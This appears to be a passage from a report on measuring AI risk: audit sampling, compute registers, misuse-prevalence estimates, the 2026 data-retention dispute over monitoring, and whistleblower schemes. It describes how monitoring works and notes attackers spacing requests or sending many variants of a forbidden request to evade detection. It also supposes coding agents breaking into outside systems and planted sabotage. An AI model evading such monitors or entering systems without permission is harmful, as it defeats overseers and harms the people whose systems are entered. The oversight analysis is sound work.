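These checks help because several of them don't depend on the inspected country's honesty. They are also more intrusive, and countries can refuse them. More than 140 countries have an Additional Protocol in force, but Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

### Registers of AI systems and computing sites

An AI register has the same weakness if companies decide what goes on it. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems. As originally passed, it also required companies to register systems in sensitive fields that they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping that requirement to reduce paperwork. Regulators would then lose a list of the systems whose classification they might want to question.

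Other proposals would track computing hardware, which is harder to hide than software. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, published a draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligent AI. It would require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen such chips fit in two ordinary servers, so a complete list of these clusters would be very hard to compile. The draft therefore provides for inspections of suspected undeclared sites, much as the Additional Protocol does.

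The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China the year before. The range is so wide because little is known about chips that have left the official records, and their owners are unlikely to register them voluntarily.

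A register of sites would give inspectors places to look, and they could check it against electricity use, chip sales and satellite images. Even a perfect register wouldn't show which models run at those sites or what people do with them.

### One set of audits for two jobs

Once an overseer has a list, it has to decide which cases to examine. Targeted audits find more problems, while random audits show how common problems are. The IRS runs the two separately, with about 15,000 random audits a year. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with the IRS, tests whether a single set of audits could serve both purposes.

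Their method, adaptive bin sampling, works as follows:

1. A computer model trained on past audits predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method sorts the returns into groups with similar predictions.
3. It gives riskier groups a larger share of the audits, but gives every group some chance.
4. Within each group, it picks returns at random.
5. When the results arrive, it weights each one by the inverse of that return's chance of selection.

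The last step is the same correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed for police patrols. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 firms on its list, and 100 of them look risky. It draws 50 of the risky firms and 45 of the other 900, and finds serious problems at 20 of the risky ones and three of the others. Each audited risky firm stands for two firms, and each of the others stands for 20. The estimate is therefore

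20 × 2 + 3 × 20 = 100 firms, or 10%

Without the weights, the regulator would report 23 out of 95, or 24%. But the weights also make the estimate more sensitive to chance, since one more bad firm among the 45 would have raised it by 20 firms.

Henderson and colleagues tried several methods on returns from the IRS's random audits of 2006 to 2014, for which they already knew the examiners' findings. Each method selected 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000 and estimated average misreporting across the population. The researchers repeated this 20 times with different subsets of the data.

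| How the audits were chosen and the estimate made | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| All targeted, with a model's estimate | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% at random, with a model's estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% at random, with an estimate from that 10% alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
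| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Adaptive bin sampling found only 5% less unpaid tax than pure targeting, a difference that could be due to chance, while the all-random design found 71% less. Adaptive bin sampling also audited far fewer compliant taxpayers than the all-random design, which helps address the common objection that random audits waste effort on cases where there is nothing to find.

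The 0.4% bias is small because errors in opposite directions almost cancelled out over 20 runs. With bias and spread combined, a single estimate from adaptive bin sampling was typically about 31% off, compared with about 19% for pure targeting and 10% for the design with a 10% random share and a model's estimate. An agency that needs one good estimate this year might reasonably prefer that last design.

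Henderson and colleagues argue that public agencies need a guarantee against bias. This seems right for a figure that will guide policy for years, because chance errors shrink as audits accumulate, while an agency that audits only targeted cases can't tell how biased its estimate is. They also found settings that reduced the spread to 24.5% at the cost of about $1 million in unpaid tax over the period.

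These results come from a simulation that leaves out how taxpayers might react to new audit rules. It also treats what examiners found as the truth, so income they missed doesn't count as evasion. An AI regulator would have no record of thousands of past audits from which to predict risk, so in its first years it would need to choose a larger share of its audits at random.

Small firms with low-risk products can fairly complain about any audit lottery, since it will sometimes pick them for no reason. A regulator can make their chance of selection very low, or pay for the audit. If the regulator exempts them completely, it shouldn't make claims about them.

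So few developers build the most advanced models that an overseer could examine every developer. Random selection would then be more useful inside each company, for choosing which training runs, deployments and transcripts the evaluators based there should review.

### Are random audits too shallow?

How an overseer chooses cases is a separate decision from how thoroughly it examines them, so random audits need not be superficial. Specialist investigators may object that random audits spread effort too thinly to find anything well hidden, and the offshore accounts that the IRS's random audits missed support this objection.

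Suppose a regulator has 1,000 working days for audits, and 10% of a large group of firms have a serious hidden problem. If it spent one day on each of 1,000 firms and detected 5% of the problems, it would find about five and report a rate of 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%. If it instead spent 20 days on each of 50 random firms and detected 80% of the problems, it would find about four and report a rate of 8%, with an interval from about 2% to 19%. The second estimate is much less precise, but only its interval includes the true rate.

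To choose between such plans, the regulator needs to know the detection rates. It can measure them by planting problems and counting how many the examiners find. In 2015, according to ABC News, undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. An AI developer could similarly mix staged transcripts of sabotage into the real ones its reviewers read. The measured detection rate would probably be too high, because the staff can plant only the kinds of sabotage they have thought of.

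### How platforms measure what they failed to flag

Social media companies use random samples to measure how much harmful content people see. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook took action on 26.9 million pieces of hate speech, up from 22.1 million in the previous quarter. Nobody could tell from these counts alone whether hate speech had grown or Facebook had become better at finding it.

Facebook also samples views of content, and reviewers judge whether each view showed a violation. Prevalence is the estimated share of views that did. The prevalence of hate speech fell from 10 or 11 views in every 10,000 to seven or eight over the same two quarters, while removals rose. Facebook samples views instead of posts because a post that a million people see can do more harm than one that nobody sees.

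The figure still depends on reviewers recognising hate speech, and it covers only the service Facebook samples. It excludes encrypted WhatsApp messages, for instance.

An AI provider could measure the prevalence of harmful conversations in the same way. Serious misuse is rare, so a simple random sample might contain none. The provider could read a larger share of the conversations its classifier flags and a smaller share of the rest.

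Say the service has a million conversations in a month and the classifier flags 10,000. Reviewers read a random 1,000 of these and find 300 harmful ones, which suggests 3,000 among all the flagged conversations. They also read a random 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and find two harmful ones, which suggests another 990. The estimated total is about 3,990, or 0.4% of all conversations, and the classifier flags about 75% of them. A provider that counted only flagged conversations would report 3,000 and not know how many it had missed.

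The estimate for unflagged conversations is rough, because two cases in 2,000 are consistent with anything from about 120 to 3,600 harmful conversations in the whole group. The provider could narrow this range by reading more conversations, but its staff would then be reading those of more people nobody suspects of anything.

### The dispute over zero data retention

No one can sample conversations that were not kept. Many businesses had zero-data-retention contracts, which led to a dispute in 2026 over how much the developers of the strongest models should be able to see.

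On June 9, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all prompts and outputs for its strongest models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A system that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it can't detect the pattern.

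By default, Anthropic's staff couldn't read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open conversations that automated systems had flagged, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

Customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from many developers, had particular reason to object. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that model developers had never seen Bedrock customers' data before. Some healthcare companies had contracts that let them process patients' records with Amazon, but no such contract with Anthropic. European customers worried that US authorities could demand the data. Security teams had no warning because the new setting arrived with the models.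 According to Anthropic's policy page, retained data from Bedrock now stays with Amazon, so that part of the arrangement seems to have changed.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on private questions, also chose not to run its verified tests on it, because Anthropic would have stored the questions. The storage rule let Anthropic see more misuse, but it also deprived the public of an independent test. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt it.

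On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a different approach called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests. The conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. The customer receives any alert in full, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share more if it wants to appeal.

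On September 1, Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, under their own keys. Automated systems search it for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. Alerts go to the customer's security staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, although Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part.

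Eligible customers could meanwhile use Fable 5 with ordinary zero data retention. During those months, Anthropic presumably could not look for patterns across their requests, although it had given the need to do so as its reason for the June rule. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the new system reached public beta in November.

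| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where conversations are stored | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | With the customer, if it chooses this |
| Whose staff can read flagged conversations | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer's | The customer's |
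| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer |

The privacy objection to central storage is serious. Thieves can steal stored data and courts can demand it. In *The New York Times*' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. Zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. The newer systems reduce this risk while still searching for patterns, which seems an improvement, at least for customers who trust the software. But *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted in August that neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its criteria for flagging a conversation.

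### Could outsiders learn a rate from these systems?

The new systems are better at warning individual customers than at showing how common misuse is. A bank alerted to a stolen password can cancel the password, but it sees only its own alerts. OpenAI could count alerts across all its customers by category and severity. It is less clear what totals Anthropic will have, because Pogorelec reports that the cloud provider runs the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages. Some of the information may therefore never reach Anthropic.

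A complete count of alerts still wouldn't give the rate of misuse. Some alerts are false alarms, and often only the customer can tell which. The count also leaves out any misuse the software missed. To estimate how much it missed, somebody would have to read a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag, and neither company's published design seems to include this.

Attackers may also learn to avoid the software. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how far back its system checks, and Help Net Security notes that the length of this period affects how much an attacker could hide by spacing out requests. An alert that goes only to the customer is also of little use if the customer is misusing the model. Such misuse may be rare, because checks on individual requests continue and only eligible organisations can join, but outsiders would have no way to find out.

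OpenAI's published rules for developers allow it to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers after written notice. If it needs to investigate a severe risk, it can store conversations that its classifiers flag and have staff read them. Because these audits are targeted, they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. Under another arrangement, without routine human review, OpenAI may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated checks. If that sample were random, it could be used to estimate how common misuse is, but only misuse that software can recognise.

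Customers could produce a better estimate without sending the developer any conversations. Each customer's staff could read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations and report only the totals to an outside body, which would combine them. This would take staff time, and because customers would be judging their own conduct, the outside body would need to repeat some of the readings, using people with permission to see the data. In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more honestly under a system that included repeat measurements.

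### Protecting people who report problems

Some problems come to light only if someone inside a company speaks up. Aviation has a well-tested way of encouraging this. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington misunderstood when they could descend. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

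The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing them. The FAA gives up some punishments in return for information it would otherwise never get. It can't use the reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it in some other way, provided the pilot has had no recent violations.

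Protection for AI company staff is narrower. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but it covers only those whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across an alarming log might not qualify. The state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but a model can behave alarmingly without anyone breaking the law. In the EU, people who report violations of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026 and can contact the AI Office anonymously.

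These laws mainly help people who accuse their employers of wrongdoing. Aviation's scheme also helps people who made a mistake themselves, and they are often the first to know about it. Under a similar scheme, the engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet could report it without accusing anyone. There seems to be no such scheme for AI. The White House task force's proposal to limit liability would protect companies, but they could still discipline the engineer.

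Keeping reporters anonymous would be harder in an AI scheme than in aviation, because many thousands of pilots fly similar routes, while perhaps a dozen people know the details of a particular training run. The body that receives the reports might have to wait and combine several before publishing anything. Some critics will also object that immunity lets careless people off lightly. Aviation partly addresses this by excluding deliberate violations and crimes.

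### What should a published safety figure state?

Readers can judge a safety figure only if they know how its publisher arrived at it. At a minimum, the publisher should state:

- the population, meaning which systems, uses and dates the figure is about, including any that the publisher couldn't examine
- the coverage, or the share of that population that somebody examined
- how the publisher chose the cases, and each case's chance of selection if it drew them at random
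- the detection rate, and how the publisher measured it
- the exposure, or the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened.

A hypothetical developer might publish this: "In October, our coding agents had internet access in 10 million sessions. We could not read 2 million of these because of zero data retention. We reviewed a random sample of 4,000 from the other 8 million (0.04% of all sessions) and found two in which an agent entered an outside system without permission. In tests, our reviewers found half of the break-ins we had planted."

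These figures suggest that agents broke into outside systems in roughly 0.1% of the 8 million readable sessions, or about 8,000 times. Because the sample contained only two cases, the true number could plausibly be from about 1,000 to 29,000, or higher if real break-ins are harder to spot than planted ones. The estimate leaves out 2 million sessions, but a reader can test how much the total would change if agents behaved worse in those.
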